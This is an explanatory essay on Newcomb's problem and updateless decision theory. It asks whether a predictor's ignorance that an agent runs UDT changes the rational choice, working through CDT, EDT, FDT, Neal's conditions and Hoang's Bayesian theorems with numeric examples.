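# What the Predictor Knows: Newcomb's Problem for an Agent That Reasons over All Mathematically Possible Universes

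## Newcomb's problem and an agent that reasons over possible universes

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An agent faces two boxes and may take one or both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice and put a large sum in one box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about which choice is rational, and the puzzle has become a standard test for rival theories.

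In one of those theories, updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses its program's output based on the effects that output would have across many mathematically possible universes. A universe here is any program or other mathematical structure that could describe a world. Some of these universes contain predictors, which differ in how much they know about the agent. The details of the problem and of the algorithm determine whether the agent may assume that no predictor ever knows it runs UDT, and whether that assumption would change which choice is rational.

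### The boxes and the two arguments

According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the mathematician David Kruskal. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), Nozick asks readers to imagine a being that, as far as they know, has never predicted one of their choices incorrectly. Later authors often specify the predictor's accuracy. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a predictor that has been right 99% of the time.

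A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box (one-boxing), and nothing if it expected the agent to take both (two-boxing). The predictor has already made its forecast, set the contents of the opaque box, and left.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
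| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that, in either column, the agent who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than the agent who takes only the opaque one. A friend who could see into the opaque box would always recommend taking both, whether she saw a million dollars or nothing. Causal decision theory (CDT) turns this into a rule: choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Let *q* be the probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is then worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Since the act cannot cause *q* to change, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*.

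The case for one-boxing starts from the observation, in Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's Problem*, that people who take only the opaque box tend to walk away rich, while people who take both tend to walk away poor. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 given one-boxing and $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000 given two-boxing, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

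Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split nearly evenly over what it is. It also cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers took both boxes and 31.2% took one. Two-boxers grant that one-boxers end up richer, but reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people.

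EDT also has trouble with the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent gives up smoking anyway, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that agents should not choose actions for the good news they would bring, and most people would probably agree.

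A CDT agent will accept an offer to bind itself to one-boxing if the offer comes before the predictor makes its forecast, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. It will refuse the same offer after the predictor has left. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the online forum where much of this literature appeared, calls this fault dynamic inconsistency and presents UDT as the remedy. A UDT agent should behave as though it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make.

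### Dai's algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, which contains all of its memories and sensory data. From these it must produce an output string, Y, which is its decision. "Run S" does not answer how it should choose Y, because the aim is to work out what S should be.

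Dai starts with abstract computations and leaves physics for later. Suppose that S, on input X, returns Y rather than some other string Z. Any program that calls S with input X then receives Y, and someone who knows the program's text can trace how this changes its remaining steps. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y. The logical consequences are a wider class that also includes effects on programs that never call S. If a program calls a different routine S′ that always gives the same output as S, then the output of S also determines what that program does. S′ may also match S only partly, by agreeing with it on some inputs or by reproducing just the first bit of its output. This wider class matters a good deal for Newcomb's problem because a predictor may have built its own model of the agent without running the agent's code.

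The physical world is also modeled as a program, a universe that contains S. (Dai speaks of programs for simplicity but allows for universes that no program could compute.) The agent may be unsure which program describes its universe, so its designer gives it a list of all the programs it cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Running these programs produces the execution histories E1, E2, E3 and so on, one for each program. A utility function U assigns a single number to the whole list of histories, because an agent might care about what happens in one universe differently depending on what happens in another. If the agent has no such cross-preferences, each program can be given a weight, which Dai treats as a probability, and each history its own utility.

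One component is still missing. An agent with limited powers cannot see everything that would follow from S returning Y, even when all of it is a matter of logic. Dai therefore assumes a subroutine, the "mathematical intuition", that estimates the consequences. The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Receive the input X.
2. For each possible output Y, suppose that S returns Y on input X, and let the mathematical intuition assign a probability P_Y to every possible list of histories.
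3. Compute the expected utility of Y by summing over those lists: EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E1, E2, E3, …) × U(E1, E2, E3, …).
4. Return Y*, the output with the highest expected utility.

Dai acknowledges that the third step is a placeholder, since nobody has shown that maximising expected utility is the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. He also lists two open problems, how to form such mathematical beliefs at all and how to translate human preferences about a physical universe into preferences about a program. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, Tyrrell McAllister (2011) restates the algorithm more formally and notes that the mathematical intuition does not need the complete source code of P1, P2 and the rest, only enough information about each program to estimate how its history varies with the agent's output. The formalism does not specify how to make these estimates, which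 is a large gap because the agent's decision depends almost entirely on them in any problem with a predictor.

### Why the agent does not update on what it sees

A conventional Bayesian agent would first use X to rule out the universes it contradicts, then rescale the probabilities of the rest and look for the best act in those that remain. In Dai's procedure, the agent instead uses X to identify which call to S it is answering, and keeps every program on the list with its original weight.

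For most programs this makes no practical difference. If a program never calls S with input X, and nothing in it depends on what S would return, then its history adds the same amount to the score of every candidate Y, so the agent doesn't need to set its probability to zero. But a universe may conflict with everything in X and still contain a predictor that works out what S *would* return on X. An updating agent would rule out that universe, even though the choice of Y affects what happens there.

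Dai's example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, the customary name for a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin has landed heads. An agent that updates on this result sees only a choice between $100 and $0, and keeps its money. Dai's agent still gives the tails universe a weight of one half. With a perfect predictor, the output "pay" has an expected value of ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050, while "refuse" leaves the agent with $100 on either branch, so the agent pays.

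Such an agent still uses evidence. Dai gives a second example in which S must state the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls will be red, and earns a score for accuracy. The best outputs are the ordinary Bayesian ones, the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. S returns different outputs for different histories of draws because this raises its average score over all possible orders. *UDT1.01*, a later forum essay, uses the phrase "observations are for locating yourself" to describe this role of evidence.

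The standard form of Newcomb's problem hardly tests this feature, because X contains no information about whether the opaque box is full. A variant with two transparent boxes does test it. In this variant, the predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents who see two full boxes take both, so, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, they will almost always find the second box empty. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, the forum writer AlephNeil (2010) states the general pattern that one-boxing is the best strategy for an agent that conditions on nothing, while two-boxing becomes best once the agent conditions on what the predictor predicted.

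### Why the list includes all of mathematics

Dai suggests that the list of programs should by default include every mathematical structure. He borrows the physicist Max Tegmark's idea of a Level IV multiverse, in which everything that exists mathematically also exists physically. An agent that considers all these structures needs preferences over them, perhaps in the form of a utility function over statements in formal set theory. It then tries to "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason or form intuitions about.

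Dai gives two reasons for including all mathematical structures. First, we cannot rule out that they all exist physically, and a decision theory that left some out would prejudge the question. Second, we may care about certain structures directly, in which case it makes no difference whether they exist "physically". Both reasons support including a structure but leave open how much weight it should get, which can greatly affect the choice. Dai also concedes that his two open problems now need solutions in their most general form. A range this wide will contain predictors of every kind, from one that has the agent's full source code to one that has only unreliable second-hand information about the agent.

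### Newcomb's problem as a program

Dai writes his examples as short programs in the language Python. Newcomb's problem in the same style looks like this:

```
def P():
    if Omega_Predict(S, X) == "one-box":
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    if S(X) == "one-box":
        payout = opaque
    else:
        payout = opaque + 1000
```

The agent's output enters in two places. `S(X)` is the choice itself, and `Omega_Predict(S, X)` is the earlier forecast, which gives what `S` would return on the same input.

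Suppose Omega never errs. If S returns "one-box", `Omega_Predict(S, X)` also returns "one-box", the opaque box receives $1,000,000, the program takes the upper branch of its second test, and the payout is $1,000,000. If S returns "two-box", `Omega_Predict(S, X)` returns "two-box", the opaque box stays empty, and the payout is $1,000. The other two payouts in the table, $1,001,000 and $0, never occur. The agent therefore returns "one-box". It replaces each call with the supposed answer and follows the program from there, so it doesn't have to simulate itself inside a simulation of Omega without end.

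If Omega is fallible, the mathematical intuition has to supply the probability *a* that Omega predicts one-boxing if S returns "one-box", and the probability *b* that Omega predicts one-boxing if S returns "two-box". Returning "one-box" then has an expected payoff of *a* × $1,000,000, and returning "two-box" has an expected payoff of *b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so the agent one-boxes whenever *a* − *b* is greater than 0.001. This difference measures how much the prediction depends on the agent's procedure. For a 99% predictor, it is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the agent one-boxes. For a predictor that tosses a coin, it is zero and the agent takes both boxes, so UDT does not recommend one-boxing in every case.

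The same scheme applies to the smoking lesion problem. The part of the program that determines the lesion does not depend on S, so the agent smokes. AlephNeil reaches this result by having the agent discard the supposed correlation between lesion and decision. One reader replied that reframing the problem to get the correct answer "seems like cheating".

That complaint has some merit, and it applies to Newcomb's problem too. Someone could write the first test as `Omega_Predict(S1, X)`, where S1 is a fixed text that happens to be identical to S, and then hold the forecast constant while varying the output of S. The agent would then two-box, as a causal decision theorist would. The program with S in both places seems a more faithful translation of a story about a reliable predictor, but it already assumes that the forecast varies with the agent's output, which is most of what one-boxers and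 two-boxers disagree about.

In 2010 Dai revised the algorithm to choose a whole policy instead of a single output, which didn't change its verdict on Newcomb's problem. The revised version, UDT 1.1, first finds the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, then returns the output that mapping assigns to the input X. This helps in cases like one described on LessWrong, where an agent sees the result of a coin toss and picks $10 or $20, but gets nothing unless it would have picked the same sum had the coin landed the other way. UDT 1.0 can get stuck choosing $10, while UDT 1.1 always chooses $20.

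Under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent asks which output of its decision function would yield the best outcome. For each output, it imagines changes in everything that depends on that output and nothing else. An FDT agent one-boxes for much the same reason as a UDT agent, though Soares reports that Dai would rather derive an output's consequences by conditioning, as EDT does, than rely on causal graphs, as FDT does.

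The first line of the program seems to conflict with the assumption that no predictor knows the agent runs UDT. `Omega_Predict` takes two arguments, the agent's entire decision procedure, S, and the exact input on which the agent will run it. Dai sets up counterfactual mugging in the same way, and AlephNeil remarks that the rest of the universe's program may read the agent's code and try to simulate it. The theory's own standard examples therefore appear to include a predictor that already knows everything about how the agent decides, and the agent still gets the million. However, having a program's text is not quite the same as recognising which decision theory the program implements.

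## What it means to assume that the predictor never knows

A predictor that has the agent's code can run it, see that the output is "one-box", and fill the box, much as someone can run a chess program without knowing how it picks its moves. A usable definition of the assumption therefore has to distinguish having the agent's code from knowing that the code is UDT.

Under the ignorance assumption, in every universe the agent gives weight to, no predictor knows when it makes its forecast that the agent's choice will come from UDT. To know this, a predictor needs a true and well-founded belief that the agent chooses in this updateless way. It doesn't need to know the name "UDT", and having the code is not enough.

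No author appears to have stated or defended the assumption in this general form, so it can only be tested as a proposition. The nearest precedent is a comment beneath *Towards a New Decision Theory*, in which two skilled human players each design an AI. The AIs play a single prisoner's dilemma "with their source codes hidden from each other". In this game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. The precedent covers only one game, and it hides the code but not the decision theory, so either side might still guess that the other runs something like UDT.

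### What a predictor can know

| What the predictor knows | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies in a population | Most philosophy students take both boxes. | A probability for this agent's act, if the agent is typical; nothing about its procedure |
| The agent's likely act | This agent will take one box. | None of the other items, since many procedures lead to the same act |
| The kind of decision theory | This agent runs UDT. | That the agent has a self-model, since Dai's algorithm has access to its own code; the act only with further facts |
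| The source code | Here is the text of S. | The output on any given input, with enough computing time; not the actual input, and not necessarily the kind of theory |
| The input | The agent has these memories and will see these boxes. | Nothing about the code, unless the memories describe it |
| That the agent has a self-model | The agent can read its own code. | Neither the content of the code nor the theory behind it |
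| That the agent can model the predictor | The agent can work out this forecast. | That the agent has information about the predictor; nothing about its theory |

Knowing which decision theory an agent follows isn't enough to determine what it does. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, shows why by giving each agent two separate variables that together determine its act: D for the decision theory it follows and M for its subjective model of the world. For example, two CDT agents with the same tastes may differ over whether to smoke because only one of them believes that smoking causes cancer.

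A UDT agent's choice depends on *a* − *b*, which the agent has to estimate for itself. So a predictor that knows only that the agent runs UDT still has to work out how reliable the agent thinks the predictor is.

The code and input together do determine the act, which is why the hard case is hard. Suppose a predictor that has never heard of decision theory receives S and X on a disk, runs S on X in a sealed machine, reads "one-box" and puts in the million. Its forecast still depends completely on the agent's output, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Now suppose someone tells it that S implements UDT. If it keeps using the same method, it gets the same answer and fills the same box. Learning this makes the ignorance assumption false of this predictor, but it doesn't change the agent's best choice.

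The predictor could use an equivalent routine S′ instead of S, perhaps a huge table of inputs and answers that contains no reasoning to recognise as UDT. If having S counted as knowing that the agent runs UDT, the assumption would be false in Dai's own examples. The narrower definition makes the assumption more likely to be true, but the assumption then rules out much less.

### Ignorance, false belief and unused knowledge

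A predictor that doesn't know the agent runs UDT may have no view about the agent's decision theory, or a mistaken one. Suppose it wrongly believes that the agent runs CDT and, for that reason alone, leaves the opaque box empty. Its forecast would be the same whatever S returned, so *a* and *b* are both zero. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If the predictor instead wrongly believes that the agent runs EDT and always fills the box, *a* and *b* are both one. The agent again takes both boxes, but gets $1,001,000.

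Like the predictor with the sealed machine, these two don't know that the agent runs UDT, so the ignorance assumption is true of all three. Yet the agent should take one box in the sealed-machine case and two boxes in the other cases.

A predictor may also know that the agent runs UDT but not use that knowledge. For example, the rules might require it to forecast from the agent's height. In Dai's notation, `Omega_Predict` would still receive S, but the function's body would not refer to it. The agent would then face the same payoffs as with a predictor that used the same rule but had never heard of UDT. The predictor's knowledge affects the choice only insofar as it changes how the forecast depends on the agent's output.

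### Three readings of "can be assumed"

Someone who invents a puzzle can legitimately stipulate that the predictor has never heard of UDT, just as they can stipulate that the transparent box holds $1,000. But this settles nothing about any other puzzle.

An agent might instead believe that the predictor is ignorant because of evidence, such as learning that it relies on a questionnaire with no questions about decision theory. Such a belief comes in degrees, and even a high degree may not be enough to justify two-boxing. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the predictor knows nothing about the agent and tosses a fair coin, and 1% sure that the predictor knows the agent's procedure and forecasts its choice perfectly. Then *a* is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505, and *b* is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.495. One-boxing is worth $505,000 and two-boxing is worth $496,000. An agent that rounded 99% up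 to certainty would take both boxes and give up $9,000 in expectation.

On the strongest reading, the assumption is that there is no possible universe in which the predictor knows that the agent uses UDT. But if the agent's list includes all mathematical structures, it includes programs in which the predictor does know this. A single such program with nonzero weight makes the assumption false. One could instead claim that these programs have too little weight to affect the choice, but that would need an argument about weights.

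### How much the usual statement leaves open

The standard versions of Newcomb's problem leave open which of these things the predictor knows. Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's response to letters from *Scientific American* readers. Nozick suggests that the predictor may be a graduate student from another planet who measures our brains to check a theory of terrestrial psychology, or that it may be God. The student could predict our choices without any notion of decision theory, whereas God would presumably know exactly how each player decides. Nozick also writes, "You know these facts, he knows you know them and so on," which makes the rules common knowledge but doesn't cover the player's decision procedure.

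Some readers noticed a related gap. They said their choice would depend on whether the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to think about the problem, because only then could their thinking affect it. Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favored one box and 37 favored two, while 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent and four maintained that the predictor could not exist. (The other five recommended cheating.)

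Maitzen and Wilson (2003) quote a version in which the predictor has studied the player's personality and past behavior in detail. They argue that the problem is ill-formed because it contains a hidden regress. Even if it is well-formed, "a detailed study" could mean anything from a few statistics to a full account of how the player reasons.

### Neal's conditions

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, by the statistician Radford Neal (2026), is the most careful recent attempt to fill in the details. Neal lists thirteen conditions for a valid Newcomb problem, most of which he considers uncontroversial. The participants are human. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It examines each participant, perhaps looks at their history, and fills the boxes, whose contents then stay fixed. After that, the participant enters a deliberation room, with ample time to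 think and freedom to reach a new conclusion. Participants care only about the money they get from this one episode.

On accuracy, Neal requires the predictor to be right with the same probability, *R*, for people who take one box and people who take two:

Pr(predicted one | takes one) = Pr(predicted two | takes two) = *R*

These are probabilities for an outside observer, based for example on past results. If an agent may use them as its own *a* and *b*, then *a* = *R* and *b* = 1 − *R*, so *a* − *b* exceeds 0.001 whenever *R* is greater than 0.5005. Above that value, EDT recommends taking one box and CDT still recommends taking two, so the theories disagree even when the predictor is far from perfect.

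The requirement of equal accuracy also answers an objection in Isaac Levi's *Newcomb's many problems* (1978; first published 1975). As Neal reports it, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean that the predictor is usually right overall, and argued that this leaves the solution indeterminate. Suppose that 95% of participants take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. It is right 95% of the time, but it is wrong about every one-boxer, and the opaque box is always empty. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't supply the probabilities that EDT needs. Neal replies that it is natural to require accuracy for each group separately, since this measures the predictor's skill however many people choose each option. That seems a reasonable repair, though it means the looser wording was incomplete.

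Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, make the more radical claim that the usual statement conflates two incompatible games. Let *y* be the player's choice and *g* the predictor's guess. A one-boxer, whom they call Fearful, factors the joint probability as P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*). The predictor sets how its guess varies with the choice, and the player sets the probability of each choice. With a perfect predictor, the player does best by taking one box with probability 1. A two-boxer, whom they call Realist, uses P(*y* | *g*) × P(*g*). Here the predictor sets the probability of each guess, and the player chooses the same way whatever the guess, so taking both boxes always brings an extra $1,000.

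The two games are incompatible whenever the player gives both choices some probability. In Realist's game the choice is independent of the guess, so the predictor must forecast one-boxing equally often for those who take one box and those who take two. In Fearful's game a predictor with accuracy α forecasts one-boxing for a fraction α of the one-boxers and 1 − α of the two-boxers. These fractions are equal only if α is one half. Since any better accuracy makes the games incompatible, Wolpert and Benford call the stipulation of perfect prediction a red herring. They think the paradox disappears once someone specifies which game the player is in.

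Neal answers that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. A two-boxer can accept that guess and choice are correlated and still deny that the choice causes the guess, and the case for two-boxing under CDT depends only on that denial. Neal has the stronger argument here. The claim that accuracy above one half makes no difference applies only to whether the games conflict. Accuracy still affects what to do in Fearful's game, where the player should take both boxes if α is below 0.5005.

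Neal's conditions on what participants know are stricter than those in most versions. Participants believe, on strong evidence, that they know everything about the setup except the prediction itself. They know *R* and may know something about the predictor's method. Above all, nothing they know should rationally alter their judgment of the predictor's accuracy, given the act they choose. If C is the event that the prediction is correct and B is everything the participant knows, then

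Pr(C | takes one, B) = Pr(C | takes two, B) = *R*

where the probabilities are now the participant's own. B includes private facts such as having a headache, having hated a decision theory course, or feeling an initial pull toward one box. For realistic cases Neal allows small departures from *R*.

A participant can break this condition without learning anything about the boxes directly. Neal imagines that everyone chooses at random, half of them taking one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart forecasts one-boxing for the first half and two-boxing for the second, and it is right 80% of the time for both choices. But if you have settled on 0.8, you can deduce that the predictor expects you to take one box. The prediction is then certain to be right if you take one box and wrong if you take two, so *R* = 0.8 no longer applies to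 you. Similarly, Neal argues that when a predictor sorts people into categories, someone who knows both their own category and the predictor's rule for it knows too much to face a Newcomb problem.

None of the thirteen conditions requires the predictor to be ignorant of how a participant decides. Neal expects much of the predictor's skill to come from predicting each participant's decision method, "explicitly or implicitly". Under the ignorance assumption, a predictor could not identify UDT explicitly but could still capture the method implicitly, as the sealed machine does.

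The conditions cause more trouble when we consider what the agent knows. Neal points out that, if a predictor is right about 90% of people, you might suspect that some unusual trait puts you among the other 10%. Running UDT could be such a trait. If the predictor built its record by predicting human players and doesn't know that this player is different, an agent that can read its own source code has a reason to doubt that the record applies to it.

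## The agent's knowledge of itself compared with the predictor's

An agent that doubts a predictor's record can still choose well, because it needs only a rough estimate of one quantity. Let *r* be the prize in the transparent box and *R* the prize that may be in the opaque one. (*R* no longer stands for accuracy, as it did in Neal's conditions.) As before, *a* and *b* are the probabilities of a one-boxing forecast if the agent's procedure outputs one-boxing and two-boxing respectively. For an agent that values every dollar equally, one-boxing is worth *aR* and two-boxing is worth *bR* + *r*. One-boxing is therefore better exactly when

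*a* − *b* > *r*/*R*

With the usual prizes this is the threshold of 0.001.

For given prizes, only the difference between *a* and *b* matters, however high or low they are. If a predictor hardly ever forecasts one-boxing, with *a* = 0.003 and *b* = 0, one-boxing is worth $3,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. If a predictor nearly always forecasts one-boxing, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.9995, two-boxing is better by $500. The threshold for the difference depends on the prizes. With $500,000 in the transparent box, it rises to 0.5, and a predictor that is right 70% of the time about both kinds of agent (*a* − *b* = 0.4) is no longer accurate enough to justify one-boxing.

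### Why CDT ignores the difference

A causal decision theorist can accept all these probabilities and still take both boxes. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains that EDT weights the payoffs by the probability that the box is full *given each act*, while CDT uses the unconditional probability that it is full. If *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, EDT values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. If the agent also thinks it equally likely to make either choice, the unconditional probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so CDT values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. Because CDT uses the same average for both acts, the dependence between act and prediction doesn't affect the difference in their values.

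In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment discusses a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which ignoring the dependence looks like a plain mistake. You must raise your arm or keep it down, and you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. If they determine that you keep your arm down, you get $1 for keeping it down and would get $10 for raising it. If they determine that you raise it, you lose $1 for raising it and would lose $10 for keeping it down. CDT recommends raising your arm, because you can't affect the past or the laws and raising it is $9 better either way. But you already know that you will lose $1 if you raise it and gain $1 if you keep it down.

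Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep your arm down. He proposes that agents evaluate an act twice, as EDT does on the assumption that facts outside their influence determine what they do, and as CDT does on the opposite assumption. They then average the two results, weighting each by how likely they think its assumption is. A UDT agent's code S and input X determine its output, and it can't change either, so on this view it should presumably give the first assumption close to full weight.

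The same ratio of prizes appears when Sjölander compares decision theories. He imagines a policy-maker who could make everyone follow CDT or everyone follow EDT, and lets Δ be the resulting change in the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to one-box, a population of CDT agents earns more on average when Δ is below *r*/*R*. But Δ can differ from *a* − *b*. A predictor that looks only at age, sex and education may be right very often if these traits influence which theory people adopt, and its record would then suggest a large *a* − *b*. Changing someone's theory would not change these traits, however, so Δ is zero and the CDT population earns $1,000 more per person.

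Suppose a predictor learns that the agent has a self-model. As with the sealed machine, this changes nothing if the predictor forecasts as before. If it becomes more likely to predict one-boxing for every agent that can read its own code, *a* might rise from 0.7 to 0.8 and *b* from 0.2 to 0.3. Either choice is then worth $100,000 more on average, but one-boxing is still better by the same $499,000. The predictor might also decide that such agents are too hard to read and toss a coin, in which case *a* − *b* falls to zero and the agent should take both boxes. A smaller fall would change the better choice only if it took *a* − *b* below the threshold.

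### A predictor with more data than the agent

An agent's self-knowledge can also affect the difference. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) splits the player into an epistemic system, which assigns probabilities by Bayes' rule, and a decision system, which makes the choice. The epistemic system may be unsure what the decision system will do. It also prefers the option with the higher expected reward conditional on the player choosing it.

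The predictor in this model is also a Bayesian. It starts from the same prior probabilities as the epistemic system and has all of its data and more. From these it calculates a probability *ω* that the player will one-box, then tosses a biased coin to fill the opaque box with probability *ω*. If the predictor knows the decision process and all its inputs, it can simulate the choice, and the model reduces to the classical problem.

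Let *p* be the probability of one-boxing according to the player's epistemic system, strictly between 0 and 1. The epistemic system doesn't know *ω*, so it treats *ω* as a random quantity with some variance *σ*². Hoang's Theorem 2 states that it prefers one-boxing if and only if

*r*/*R* ≤ *σ*² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

The proof takes five steps:

1. If the epistemic system learned *ω*, it would adopt *ω* as its own probability of one-boxing, because the predictor has the same prior and has already taken all its data into account. So the probability of one-boxing given *ω* is *ω*, and averaging over the possible values gives E[*ω*] = *p*.
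2. Given *ω*, the coin toss is independent of the player's choice. The probability that the box is full *and* the player one-boxes is therefore *ω* × *ω* = *ω*². Its average is E[*ω*²] = *p*² + *σ*², by the definition of variance.
3. Dividing by *p*, the probability of one-boxing, gives the probability of a full box given one-boxing: *p* + *σ*²/*p*.
4. Likewise, the probability that the box is full and the player two-boxes is *ω*(1 − *ω*), which averages *p* − *p*² − *σ*². Dividing by 1 − *p* gives the probability of a full box given two-boxing: *p* − *σ*²/(1 − *p*). (The online copy misprints the last line of its proof of this lemma, but states the lemma correctly.)
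5. One-boxing is at least as good if *R*(*p* + *σ*²/*p*) ≥ *R*(*p* − *σ*²/(1 − *p*)) + *r*. Rearranging gives *r*/*R* ≤ *σ*²/*p* + *σ*²/(1 − *p*), and the two fractions add up to *σ*²/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The probabilities in steps 3 and 4 correspond to *a* and *b*, so the right-hand side of the theorem is *a* − *b* expressed in terms of what each party knows. (The theorem allows equality because Hoang counts a tie as a preference.) If we score one-boxing as 1 and two-boxing as 0, *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of the choice. The ratio is then the share of the player's uncertainty about its own choice that the predictor's extra data would remove.

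Suppose *p* = 0.5, and the epistemic system assigns equal probability to *ω* = 0.4 and *ω* = 0.6. Both values lie 0.1 from the mean, so *σ*² = 0.01 and the ratio is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. The box is full with probability 0.52 given one-boxing and 0.48 given two-boxing. One-boxing is worth $520,000 and two-boxing $481,000, so the player should take one box. If the possible values of *ω* are 0.49 and 0.51, *σ*² = 0.0001 and the ratio is 0.0004, which is below the threshold. One-boxing is then worth $500,200 and two-boxing $500,800. The preference switches when the two possible values lie about 0.016 from one half, so a very slight advantage for the predictor is enough to justify one-boxing.

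If the predictor has exactly the same data as the player, *σ*² is zero and two-boxing is better, however sure the player is of one-boxing. With *p* = 0.99, the predictor fills the box with probability 0.99 whichever choice the player makes, so the expected value is $991,000 for two-boxing and $990,000 for one-boxing. Giving the predictor more data can never lower *σ*², because the variance of a better-informed forecast equals the variance of the worse-informed one plus a non-negative term, the variance the new data are expected to add.

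At the other extreme, Hoang calls a predictor *δ*-omniscient if the player rules out any *ω* between *δ* and 1 − *δ*. As *δ* shrinks, *σ*² approaches its maximum of *p*(1 − *p*), the ratio approaches 1, and one-boxing is better whenever *R* exceeds *r*. With *p* = 0.5 and forecasts of 0.01 or 0.99, the ratio is 0.96. However, *δ* has to be small compared with both *p* and 1 − *p*. If the player is 99.9% sure that it will one-box, a predictor that is also 99.9% sure sounds nearly omniscient but may know nothing more than the player.

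In Hoang's model the predictor has all the player's data, so if the player knows that it runs UDT, the predictor knows it too. The ignorance assumption is then false in every case the theorem covers, but either choice may still be better, depending on how much else the predictor knows about the player's choice.

The predictor's knowledge of the player's self-estimate can also harm the player, as Hoang's Theorem 1 shows. A player must pick one of *n* opaque boxes. A predictor with the same prior and data calculates the probability that the player's epistemic system assigns to each pick, and puts a reward in the lowest-numbered box whose probability is at most 1/*n*. There must be such a box, since the probabilities add up to 1. The epistemic system can work out where the reward is, but it assigns probability at least 1 − 1/*n* to the decision system choosing a different box. If there are two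 boxes and the epistemic system assigns a 70% probability to the player picking box 1, the reward is in box 2. If it had been confident that the player would pick box 2, the reward would have been in box 1.

Hoang concludes that choosing the option one's own probabilities favor cannot be an algorithm, only a property that good algorithms often have. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an optimal agent, because AIXI's framework doesn't allow rewards to depend on how likely the agent was to act as it did. This restriction is stronger than the ignorance assumption, since it excludes every environment that responds to the agent's procedure. Hoang regards it as unrealistic for an agent that is part of its environment, because something else there could study the agent.

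Hoang also admits several limits to Theorem 2. If the player has all the predictor's data, it can calculate *ω*, and it should two-box provided the coin toss is independent of its choice. If each side has data that the other lacks, step 1 of the proof fails. Hoang expects the general lesson to hold but leaves the proof open, and he only conjectures that one-boxing is still favored when the priors differ and the predictor is sufficiently well informed. The case where the player knows that it runs UDT but the predictor doesn't is also unproved.

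The last limit is computing power. Exact Bayesian reasoning usually takes too much computation to carry out, and even a system that knows its own algorithm and inputs may be able to find the output only by running the algorithm. In the sealed-machine case, the predictor and the agent both have S and X, but the predictor also knows the output because it has run S on X, which the agent hasn't finished doing. For an agent with limited computing power, the result of a calculation has to count as extra data. The predictor's advantage is then as large as it can be, and one-boxing is better. A careless reading of the theorem would treat their data as equal and lead to two-boxing.

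### When the agent is certain of its choice

Hoang requires *p* to lie strictly between 0 and 1 so that one-boxing and two-boxing both have expected values to compare. The probability of a full box given two-boxing is the probability of both together divided by the probability of two-boxing. If the agent is certain that it will one-box, this becomes zero divided by zero, and the expected value of two-boxing is undefined. Hoang replies that such certainty is unrealistic, since the decision system might change slightly between an inspection and the moment it runs. One could also make the agent uncertain on purpose, but *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls this unsatisfactory.

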